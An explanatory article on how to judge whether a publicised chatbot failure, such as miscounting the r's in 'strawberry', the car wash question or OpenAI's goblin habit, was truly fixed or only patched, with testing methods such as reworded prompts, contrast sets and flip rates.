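# How to tell whether a publicised AI failure was fixed or only patched

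## What happens when an AI failure goes viral and is declared fixed?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write a reply one piece at a time. When a chatbot makes a funny mistake, users may post a screenshot, others repeat the question and get the same wrong answer, news sites report it, and the developer later announces that the problem is gone. The developer may have corrected the model itself, or added an instruction, a calculator or a filter around it. These changes can look alike from outside because any of them can make the original mistake hard to reproduce.

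OpenAI made such an announcement on 28 April 2026, when its ChatGPT account on the social network X posted "at long last" and claimed success on two questions that had embarrassed chatbots. The older question, which had done so since at least 2024, is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" (three). The other is whether someone who wants to wash their car and lives 50 metres from the car wash should walk or drive there. They should drive, since the car has to be there.

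Users tried similar questions and within hours found one that ChatGPT still got wrong. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026), one user replied with an image in which ChatGPT counted one r in "cranberry", which has three. TechRadar's editor then tried GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, which counted correctly for "strawberry" but found only two in "cranberry". GPT-5.5 also still recommended walking to the car wash, as did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported that, on the same day, ChatGPT answered both the "strawberry" and car wash questions correctly but repeatedly counted one r in "cranberry".

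The outlets agree that ChatGPT failed the "cranberry" test but disagree about whether it failed the car wash test. They may have tested different models. 9to5Google did not name the model it used, and ChatGPT's default that day was still the older GPT-5.3 Instant.

Both outlets raised the possibility of hard-coding, where a programmer writes a fixed answer to a particular input into the software. Their only evidence was the cranberry result, which has other explanations. A model whose training text contained the strawberry question thousands of times, and the cranberry question hardly ever, could fail in the same pattern without hard-coding. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, describes this effect in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, saying that a puzzle stops working once it is on Reddit because models have learned it. That seems too strong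 as a general rule. Researchers were already running experiments on the car wash question in February 2026, and TechRadar still got the wrong answer from two current models in late April.

OpenAI's records do not settle the matter. The 28 April entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covers only changes to the menu for choosing a model. A separate page, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, has no entry between 18 March and 28 May. A week after the post, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), lists gains in factual accuracy, mathematics and image analysis but does not mention counting letters. The closest thing to an explanation is a note of 24 June, in which OpenAI wrote that the model had become better at "identifying the underlying goal behind a question". The car wash question tests that skill, but the note does not mention the question.

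OpenAI can be more forthcoming than this. One day after the strawberry post, it published *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins, another much-mocked fault, to incentives in their training.

Evidence on later models is anecdotal. In September 2026 a video spread in which ChatGPT's voice mode, which had identified itself as GPT-6, counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four, and stuck to three after spelling the word aloud. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so in this case. The video is therefore weak evidence about GPT-6, but it shows that a ChatGPT user could still get a wrong letter count five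 months after "at long last". OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary text chats in October, so anyone who types "cranberry" into ChatGPT now is testing a different model from the one that failed in April.

### Why the two questions were hard

Software cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and gives the language model a number for each token instead of its letters. Gülen (2025), in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry*, gives the split for "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers. To count the r's correctly, it must have learned from its training text that "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two, and then it must add them. Gülen reported that in December 2025 ChatGPT found two r's in "strawberry" and also two in "raspberry", which splits in a similar way. Given that history, the cranberry error looks much more like the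 old fault than a new one.

Chatbots process text as tokens rather than individual letters, which explains why they miscount letters but does not excuse it. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) discusses the defence that this makes a chatbot's failure to count letters no more surprising than its failure to fry an egg. Sarkar objects that this only shifts the blame to the user, for supposedly asking a meaningless question. Sarkar also points out that probably nobody who asks how many Rs are in "strawberry" needs the answer. They want a wrong answer to laugh at or share. If so, correcting that one prompt helps almost no one. The people a fix could help are those who ask a related question, do not already know the answer, and have no reason to check it.

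*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the car wash failure, which has nothing to do with tokens, to salience bias: models base their answer on the distance given in the question, 50 metres, rather than on the unstated fact that the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) found that six of seven models with publicly available weights preferred walking, and that the stated distance pushed them towards that answer. The wrong answers in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) support the same explanation. About 70 per cent treated the question purely as one about distance, and roughly another 20 per cent added supporting reasons, such as saving fuel. The remaining tenth acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

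### Why the same question gets different answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This random sampling makes replies vary, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, even though nothing has changed.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. In its experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question in batches of 20, each under a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message). When the prompt contained only a procedure for structured reasoning, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a longer run. When the same procedure was part of two longer prompts of the kind commercial products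 use, the model got 6 out of 20 right with one and none with the other.

The 6 out of 20 matters when reading screenshots, because someone who asked once under that prompt had roughly a three in ten chance of seeing a right answer and concluding that the fault was gone. Reports on earlier models are also mixed. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some users reported that it failed a similar test with the word "blueberry", but Alvy (2025), in *Preguntas trampa para «ir a pillar» a los LLM*, tried the test and found that GPT-5 passed.

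### Where a fix can sit

Sampling explains some of the disagreement between testers. The rest can come from the several product layers around the model, and a developer can make a failure disappear at any of them.

ChatGPT first sends each message to one of several models. The app can switch a question from the fast Instant model to one that works through intermediate steps before answering. Users who exceed their allowance are moved to a smaller model that, according to OpenAI, does not appear in the menu. In 2025 OpenAI also described a router that sent conversations showing signs of acute distress to its reasoning models. A fix at this layer would send letter counting, or anything resembling the car wash question, to a stronger model. This might well work. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, told IBM that the models failing the car wash question are typically small or have "thinking" switched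 off.

Changes here need no training and can ship in a day. OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time on 10 January 2026 and again on 3 February. On 4 February it restored a setting it had lowered by accident. An outsider sees a better, perhaps slower, answer. Asking the chatbot which model is running is a poor check, as the voice-mode video showed.

On 22 April, six days before the strawberry post, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which responds to common factual questions when ChatGPT has "a high-confidence answer ready". If the feature draws on a store of prepared answers, the strawberry question would be an obvious candidate for it. OpenAI does not explain in its notes how the feature works, and no evidence links it to the strawberry post. But users can turn it off in their settings, so it is one of the few layers that a tester can remove.

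Developers can also address a failure by adding a sentence or two of plain English to the system prompt. Anthropic at one time told its Claude models to number each letter before giving a count, and the technical publisher O'Reilly described such lines as hotfixes for well-known traps. OpenAI took a similar approach to the goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes an instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, that forbids mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The habit came from training, so the instruction suppresses it in Codex without removing its cause.

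Developers like to make fixes in the system prompt because it is quick. When an update in April 2025 left ChatGPT flattering its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap while it withdrew the updated model, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who tracks these changes. Outsiders can see such a fix only if the developer publishes the prompt or someone extracts it. Anthropic publishes the core prompt for its apps, but updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The app is the finished product on a website or phone. The API (application programming interface) lets programmers send text to a model from their own software, without some of what the app adds. If a fault has gone from the app but persists in the API on the same model, the fix is probably in one of the app's outer layers.

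The product may then add material to the user's message, or hand part of the work to another program. Posch (2026), in *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly*, describes chatbot software that detects a request for arithmetic and passes it to a calculator. Letter counting is well suited to this. In an early thread on OpenAI's forum, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a user asked ChatGPT to write and run a short program that counted the r's in a misspelt "strrawberries", and got the correct answer, four. Once the software is ready, a developer can have the product do this automatically, without retraining the model. The user may see a sign that code has run, or only the number.

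Added text is harder to trace. A web search can bring in articles that describe the viral failure and give the answer. When TechRadar put the car wash question to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the reply mentioned that the question had become a popular test. Grok could have got that from a search or from its training, and we can't tell which from the reply alone. ChatGPT can also draw on a user's past chats, so someone who has already discussed the strawberry question with it may not be testing the same input as a new user. OpenAI warns that the list of sources ChatGPT displays may not include everything that shaped an answer.

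All of this reaches the model as tokens, which it turns into an answer using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers set the weights in a long initial training on text, then adjust them in post-training, using worked examples or rewards to shape the model's behaviour. Fixing a failure at this layer means more training or a direct edit to some of the weights, and is usually slower than fixing it elsewhere. Danilevsky told IBM that a single correction competes with millions of other pieces of data, and that developers cannot retrain a model for everything it gets wrong. Going back to older weights is much faster. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

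A change in the weights should show in both the app and the API, provided both serve the new version. But it may not be a genuine fix, which would remove the fault from every input where it would appear. Training on the strawberry question alone would change the weights but could leave the fault in place for "cranberry".

A filter may check the model's answer before the user sees it, and block or replace it. Filters work better for harmful content than for miscounted letters, since a filter would have to count the letters itself to recognise a mistake. Developers can adjust filters without changing the model. OpenAI wrote in its safety report for GPT-5.5 Instant that it keeps monitoring categories such as violence and self-harm after launch and adjusts its safeguards as needed. The usual signs of a filter are a stock refusal or a reply that breaks off, though a filter that replaces the answer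 may leave no sign.

Finally, the version a person gets depends on their account. Since October 2026, ChatGPT users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans have had GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats, while Free and Go users have had GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also releases many features gradually, by plan and by country. A developer can use the same controls to quickly try a correction on some accounts first, or to withdraw a faulty feature from one region. Two people can therefore report opposite results on the same afternoon and both be right. Neither TechRadar nor 9to5Google gave the plan or country of the account it used for its car wash test.

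## What makes a fix genuine?

When a developer says that a failure is fixed, it is still unclear where the change was made and how many inputs it repairs. A change to the weights may repair only a few inputs, and an added instruction or tool may repair many, although people tend to assume otherwise.

How much a fix should cover depends on the underlying fault. The failure family is the set of all inputs that would expose that fault, and the viral prompt is only its best-known member. The strawberry question's family also includes counting the r's in "cranberry", the e's in "seventeen", and letters in thousands of other words that have had no publicity.

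Location and coverage vary separately, so there are four combinations. Letter counting can illustrate all of them:

| Where the change sits | Covers little beyond the viral prompt | Covers most of the failure family |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | The model has memorised "three" as the answer to the strawberry question | The model has learned which letters its tokens contain, and can count them in any word |
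| Outside the weights | A line in the system prompt gives the strawberry answer | The product passes every request for a letter count to a small program |

A developer could truthfully describe the memorised answer as retraining, but the small program would help more users because it works for other words too, even though it leaves the model unchanged. So for the person asking, how many cases a fix covers matters more than where the fix was made.

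How widely a fix applies depends on where it is made. Corrected weights work wherever the model runs, including in other companies' products, while a program helps only in the product that contains it, and only when that product calls it. The voice-mode video shows how that last condition can fail. According to Landymore, the man who made the video asked the OpenAI employee why the voice model had not passed the question to a stronger model once the user objected to the answer, and the employee called this a "good point".

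### Three conditions

The first condition for a genuine fix is coverage, which means the fault is gone across the failure family. Nobody can test every member, so in practice this means a low error rate on a varied sample. Choosing the sample requires some theory of the cause. If models fail the car wash question because the short distance outweighs the unstated need to bring the car, the family includes questions about taking a bicycle to a repair shop round the corner, which it wouldn't if the cause were peculiar to car washes.

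A fix also must not over-correct and create new faults on similar questions. A model trained hard on the car wash question might learn to recommend driving whenever a car wash comes up. That would be the wrong advice for someone collecting a car they had left there that morning.

Finally, the fault must not reappear in a long conversation, under a different personality setting, in another product that uses the same model, or when the outer layers are removed.

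The letter-counting program fails that last requirement because the model would miscount again as soon as someone switched the program off. This makes the program a surface patch, meaning a change that stops the publicised output while the fault survives elsewhere in the family or returns when an outer layer is removed. The program could still serve every user of the app perfectly well, so it may fix the product without fixing the model. A developer who says only "fixed" leaves readers to guess which of the two they mean.

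### The goblins

OpenAI's trouble with goblins is an unusually good case to study because the company treated the cause in training, added an instruction to suppress the symptom, and wrote about both.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins first drew attention in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A rare word can still be rare after a 175 per cent rise, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

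The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which told the model to undercut pretension "through playful use of language". OpenAI thought this explained some of the whimsy. If the prompt had explained all of it, the weights would not have been at fault, and removing the prompt would have fixed the problem.

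But the mentions had been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI also examined its training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer gets an automatic score called a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers without them.

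OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread anyway, it tracked mentions of goblins during training, both with the prompt and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though they started much lower without the prompt.

OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. OpenAI then reused model-written answers as worked examples for further training, which made the model even more likely to use the word. When staff searched the worked examples for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

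The frogs matter for the first two conditions because a correction aimed only at "goblin" would have missed the raccoons and the other related failures, while one aimed at all animals would have damaged good answers about frogs. OpenAI could tell which creatures were part of the failure because it could search its own training data, whereas an outsider would have had to guess.

#### What OpenAI changed

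OpenAI's first change was to retire the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions of goblins then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. But retiring a personality removes a prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Anyone who had looked only at the earlier drop could have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly over.

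OpenAI's second change addressed the cause by removing the reward that favoured creatures and filtering training data containing the creature words. It came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

OpenAI staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so they added the instruction not to mention them. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the same sentence appears twice in Codex's instructions. Its wording is broad, covering six named creatures and every other irrelevant animal, but it applies only in Codex.

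The habit did show up elsewhere. Gizmodo describes chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee who ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a separate program for AI agents. In the logs, one agent had used "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction.

On 5 May, six days after OpenAI published its explanation, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) listed eight goblin phrases from one long ChatGPT conversation about preparing a presentation, including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer then added "And don't mention goblins!" to the personal instructions that ChatGPT applies to every chat, which is the same kind of patch that OpenAI had put into Codex. The article does not name the model, but the example shows that the habit continued in OpenAI's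 products after the explanation.

### Taking the patch off

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and launches Codex with the same model and the remaining instructions.

Removing the instruction is a much better test than comparing answers from before and after an announcement, because it changes only one thing. A developer may have changed the model, the routing and the system prompt in between, and any of these could explain a better answer. If the goblins come back over repeated tries, the fault is still in the model and the instruction was suppressing it. The tester doesn't need to know how OpenAI trained the model or rely on the company's claims.

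The test is less conclusive when the fault does not come back. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment close to this one. Its author put short questions to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, through the API, both with the full Codex prompt and with no system prompt, mostly ten times each. The questions made it easy to mention goblins. One asked for a creature beginning with G, another for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and a third for topics to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure.

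Without the Codex prompt, GPT-5.5 gave no goblins in 30 answers; the creature was a giraffe every time. The author took the results as evidence that training with rewards had not caused the habit, although OpenAI reported from its own data that it had.

The mismatch probably arises because short questions with one-word answers fall outside the failure family. OpenAI describes a habit of using creatures in metaphors, and a one-word answer has no room for a metaphor. The TidBITS examples came from a lengthy conversation. A commenter on the LessWrong post had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour, and reported that GPT-5.5 brought up goblins every other turn in one thread. So removing an outer layer can prove that a fault remains, but it can show that the fault is gone only if the tester uses inputs that used to trigger it.

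The same experiment showed a possible side effect of the ban. Asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times with no system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. GPT-5.4 answered "good" twice without the prompt and ten times with it. The ban may have caused the change, but so could any other part of the Codex prompt, which runs to more than 3,500 words. Repeating the question with only the goblin lines deleted, as OpenAI's command allows, would show whether the ban was responsible.

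Most products offer no such command. Codex is an exception because OpenAI publishes the code of its command-line version, and the instructions are on the user's machine. In the ChatGPT app, the system prompt stays on OpenAI's servers. A tester can avoid it by using the API, but that may change several other things at once.

### Did the habit disappear from later models?

The removed reward and the filtered data should take effect in models that OpenAI trained after GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's published figures stop in April 2026, and nobody seems to have released a comparable count since, so the later evidence is only indirect.

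In July, the blogger thezvi gathered reactions to the next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. In one, Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI joked that people were not talking enough about "goblinbench". The name suggests that somebody at OpenAI was testing for goblins, but the post gives no score. The users quoted on the model's writing mostly liked it, and none mentioned goblins.

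OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that GPT-6 Astra may repeat certain phrases across sessions. Its ready-made instruction against stock phrases lists "delve", "leverage" and "it's worth noting", but doesn't mention goblins or any other creatures. If unwanted mentions of goblins were still common, the list would probably include them.

This all fits with the habit having faded, and removing the reward probably had some effect. But people also stop posting about a joke once it gets old, so the posts might have stopped even if the habit remained. Counting creature words in GPT-6's longer conversations, with and without the playful style requested, would give much better evidence. OpenAI ran that kind of comparison in the spring and could run it again.

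### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Goblins were harmless. An older case shows a patch over a fault that hurt people, and how long such a patch can last.

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which automatically labelled the contents of users' pictures. Within a couple of months, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled a Black friend as a gorilla. PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes* reports that Yonatan Zunger, then Google's chief social architect, apologised and announced that the team had removed the "gorilla" tag from the database. This was a quick patch. A real fix meant improving the recognition feature, which Zunger acknowledged still needed a lot of work.

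Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) described companies that still feared repeating the mistake despite big advances in image recognition. According to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the reporters used Google Photos to search a collection of 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects. The app found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them.

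The results for cats and kangaroos make this a good test because they show that the search worked and that the app could recognise animals. The gap around primates therefore looks deliberate. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) also attributes the gap to Google limiting its service to avoid another harmful label.

The reporters also tested other companies' products. Apple Photos had nearly the same gap. Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals, according to the database's entry on the retest, *Incident 587*, so we can't infer anything about how Microsoft treats primates from its failure to find gorillas.

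Google's patch fully prevents the insult, because an app that never uses the "gorilla" label cannot apply it to a person. But it over-corrects badly, since the app can't find actual gorillas or some other animals that were never part of the original complaint. Outsiders can't tell whether the underlying fault persists, because they can't lift the block and see what the software would have answered. The model might still confuse people with gorillas, or it might have stopped years ago.

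### The case for patches

Patches can still be worthwhile. If Google had left the "gorilla" label in place in 2015 while its engineers improved the recognition software, more Black users would have opened the app to find the same insult. Removing the label stopped that at once, and losing the ability to search for gorillas was a minor drawback.

The main argument for a patch is speed. About four months passed between OpenAI's first look at the goblins and its decision to retire the Nerdy personality, and by the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training with the same fault. OpenAI could have delayed GPT-5.5 and repeated part of the training, but that would have been unreasonable for a verbal tic when adding one sentence to a long prompt would do for the time being.

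Patches are also easier to contain and undo than changes to training. OpenAI intended its Nerdy reward for one personality, but the goblin references it encouraged spread far beyond that personality. A hasty corrective reward could have similarly unintended effects. An instruction applies only where the developer puts it, and the developer can delete it the same day if it causes trouble.

A patch removes the complaints that would otherwise push a developer to find the cause. OpenAI investigated because users and its own staff kept running into goblins. If OpenAI had put the ban in every product in November, there would have been far fewer sightings to investigate, and the reward might have stayed in place for the next model. A developer can guard against this by continuing to test the model without the patch.

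It also helps to say openly that the patch is temporary. OpenAI told users that the Codex instruction was there because GPT-5.5 still had the fault, and showed them how to remove it. Zunger was also open about this on the day. But Google set no public date for bringing the label back, and its quick response to one user's complaint was still in place in 2023.

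## How do reworded and altered prompts expose a narrow fix?

Outsiders can't look inside Google's recognition software or search OpenAI's training data, but they can change the prompt. If a developer has fixed only the viral prompt, a small change to it may bring the old mistake back. The ChatGPT user who tried "cranberry" within hours of the strawberry announcement ran this kind of test. Researchers test more systematically, using several kinds of altered prompt that each reveal a different sort of narrow fix.

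For the car wash question, the tests could look like this:

| Test | Altered prompt | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test: new wording, same answer | My car is filthy and there's a car wash 50 metres down the road. Do I go on foot or take the car? | Take the car | The fix depends on the viral wording |
| Contrast test: a small change that reverses the answer | I want to buy a gift card at the car wash, 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk | The model has learned "drive" without the reason for it |
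| Sibling test: another case of the same fault | I need to fill up my car. The petrol station is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Drive | The fix covers car washes only |
| Irrelevant context | The viral question, plus the price of the wash and the colour of the car | Drive | Extra details can still crowd out the purpose of the trip |
| Another language or format | The viral question in Spanish, or as a form with two boxes to tick | Drive | The fix works only on English text or in ordinary chat |
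| A longer task | A request to plan six Saturday errands, one of them the car wash | A plan that takes the car | The model gets it right only when someone asks directly |

Passing an invariance test is weak evidence of a genuine fix, because people posted the viral question in many wordings and a model may have learned them all. If the model repeatedly fails one, the fix doesn't cover even the question the developer announced it for. The longer task comes closest to ordinary use, because someone planning a Saturday isn't looking for a trick and might not notice the mistake until they arrive at the car wash without a car.

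These methods predate ChatGPT. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. It combines simple questions with known answers, invariance tests, where a change to the input should leave the output the same, and directional expectation tests, where a change should move the output in a predictable direction. The last two work even when the tester doesn't know the right answer. For example, if a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same sum, at least one is wrong.

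*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) added a strict way to score such tests. A contrast set is a group of inputs that differ only slightly from an existing test question, each with its own right answer. A model passes only if it gets them all right. A model that always answers "drive" would score 50 per cent if the viral question and the gift card question were marked separately, but it would fail the pair under the strict rule.

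### A question where walking is right

A model can correctly answer "drive" for a bad reason. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a test by Opper, a company whose software connects customers to many models. Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, recommended driving on the first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten further tries, Sonar produced the same argument but recommended walking every time.

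*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports a similar result from its experiment with long system prompts. Under one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave six right answers, but only two mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. That count may be too low, because it came from a software search for set phrases. Anyone who graded only the final answer would have marked all six correct.

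The gift card question comes from *The Model Says Walk*, which turns the idea into a benchmark named CORE-100. The benchmark has 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit removes that requirement and reverses the right answer. One pair differs only in whether the object to be moved is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp.

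In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options. The researchers recorded how often a model chose the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applied (p_A) and how often it chose the same option when the requirement was absent (p_R). The model's selectivity is the difference, p_A − p_R, which is 1 for a model that always adapts its answer correctly and 0 for one that always answers "drive".

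| | p_A (should be high) | p_R (should be low) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, with a perfect score, on questions like the viral one, but fourth on the pairs. GPT-5.4 got 92 per cent right when the requirement applied and 69 per cent when it didn't, an average of about 80 per cent, so testing only the first kind of question would overstate its accuracy by 11 or 12 points. It would overstate the accuracy of all ten models, because each of them applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than it missed one that was.

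The original fault also remained. When something had to be physically present, as the car does at a car wash, the models met the requirement only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent or more for other kinds of requirement. When a related question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models correctly answered "drive" 46 per cent of the time on average.

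#### A right answer from the wrong cause

The same researchers could read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly in the seven models with public weights. Only GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" a higher probability than "walk" for getting to the car wash. It did so on all six wordings of the question, so it appeared not to have the fault.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a coffee shop. The distance should make no difference to someone who needs the car washed. But GPT-OSS-120B leaned more towards driving as the car wash got further away, in much the same pattern as for the coffee shop. Its preference for walking was weak in general, even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. If a developer had replaced one of the other six models with this one, the viral failure would have disappeared even though the new model handled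 the requirement no differently.

Instructions meant to fix the problem can mislead in the same way. One instruction told models to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, it raised the share that Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten tries from 51 to 58 per cent. But on the prompts where a hidden requirement applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, the model's score fell from 67 to 57 per cent. A developer could have truthfully announced an overall improvement of nearly seven points, even though the change made the original fault worse.

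On CORE-100, the researchers tried three such instructions on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. They tested only one wording of each instruction, so a better wording may exist, but none of these would count as a fix.

### Counting flips

A tester can summarise the results from many pairs of prompts as a flip rate. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) defines a flip as a pair where the model gets the original right and the altered version wrong. The flip rate is the number of flips divided by the number of pairs.

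The study used 677 pairs based on GSM8K, a standard collection of school maths problems. The characters' names were changed in 341 pairs, and the numbers were written in another format in the other 336, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Neither change affects the correct answer. Three small models with public weights flipped on between 29 and 45 per cent of the pairs. The worst, Mistral-7B, flipped on 305 of the 677.

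General unreliability can account for part of a model's flip rate. Suppose a model gets the original right with probability p and, independently, the altered version right with probability q. The chance of a flip is then p × (1 − q). If the alteration makes no difference, q equals p and the chance is p × (1 − p), which peaks at 25 per cent when the model is right half the time. A flip rate well above 25 per cent therefore suggests that the alteration made the model less accurate.

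By that standard, the name changes, with flip rates of 18 to 27 per cent, may have revealed little more than general unreliability. The number-format changes did hurt performance, with flip rates of 40 to 63 per cent. The comparison is rough because Han and colleagues switched off random sampling, although a trivial change can still tip a borderline answer either way. Counting flips from wrong to right would help identify general unreliability, which should produce about as many of those as flips from right to wrong. All three models are old and small, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

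For a publicised fix, p should be close to 1, because the developer has presumably made sure that the viral prompt works. The flip rate is then the share of altered prompts that the model gets wrong. In a larger set of originals, the flips are better divided by the number of originals answered correctly, since only those can flip. If a model gets 40 out of 100 originals right and then gets 30 of those 40 wrong when the wording changes, the flip rate is 30 per cent of all pairs but 75 per cent of the originals it got right.

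### Why an average is not enough

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on a short puzzle: given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. They made four variations by changing only the numbers of brothers and sisters, none above seven.

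GPT-4 was almost always right on one variation of the puzzle and almost always wrong on another, over 60 tries each. Its average across the variations and several styles of instruction was 48 per cent, but someone who asked the worst variation would have got a wrong answer nearly every time, however often they asked. A report on a fix should therefore give the score on each altered prompt, or at least the lowest score.

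The researchers also tested whether the models failed because they lacked a basic skill. They kept the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed badly on the puzzle did well on all of these questions, so trouble with reading numbers, adding or understanding family relationships could not explain the failures.

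#### A narrow fix made on purpose

Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, answered nearly all of the four variations correctly, and did as well when Bob replaced Alice. Its score dropped sharply on a version with both Alice and Bob, which had not been public before the model's release. The researchers suspected that the published puzzle was in the training data, though a month left little time to include it and they could not inspect the data.

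So the researchers reproduced the pattern themselves. At first, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights, got almost none of the four variations right. They trained it on examples generated from the puzzle, mixed with ordinary instructions. Afterwards it was nearly always right on most of the variations and did well on the Bob version, but still failed on the version with both children.

This is what a narrow fix in the weights can look like. The most obvious tests, changing the numbers or the name, would not have exposed it because the training had covered the whole template. Only a puzzle with a slightly different structure revealed that the fault remained. A tester who puts one berry after another into the same sentence about letters could miss a remaining fault in the same way.

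#### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models did better than conventional ones on newer versions of the puzzle, which the models were less likely to have met in training. The largest conventional models averaged below 20 per cent across three such versions, while most of the larger reasoning models scored between 30 and 60 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70 per cent, and their scores varied little when the numbers in the puzzle changed. Because the training data for these two models is secret, Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen similar puzzles.

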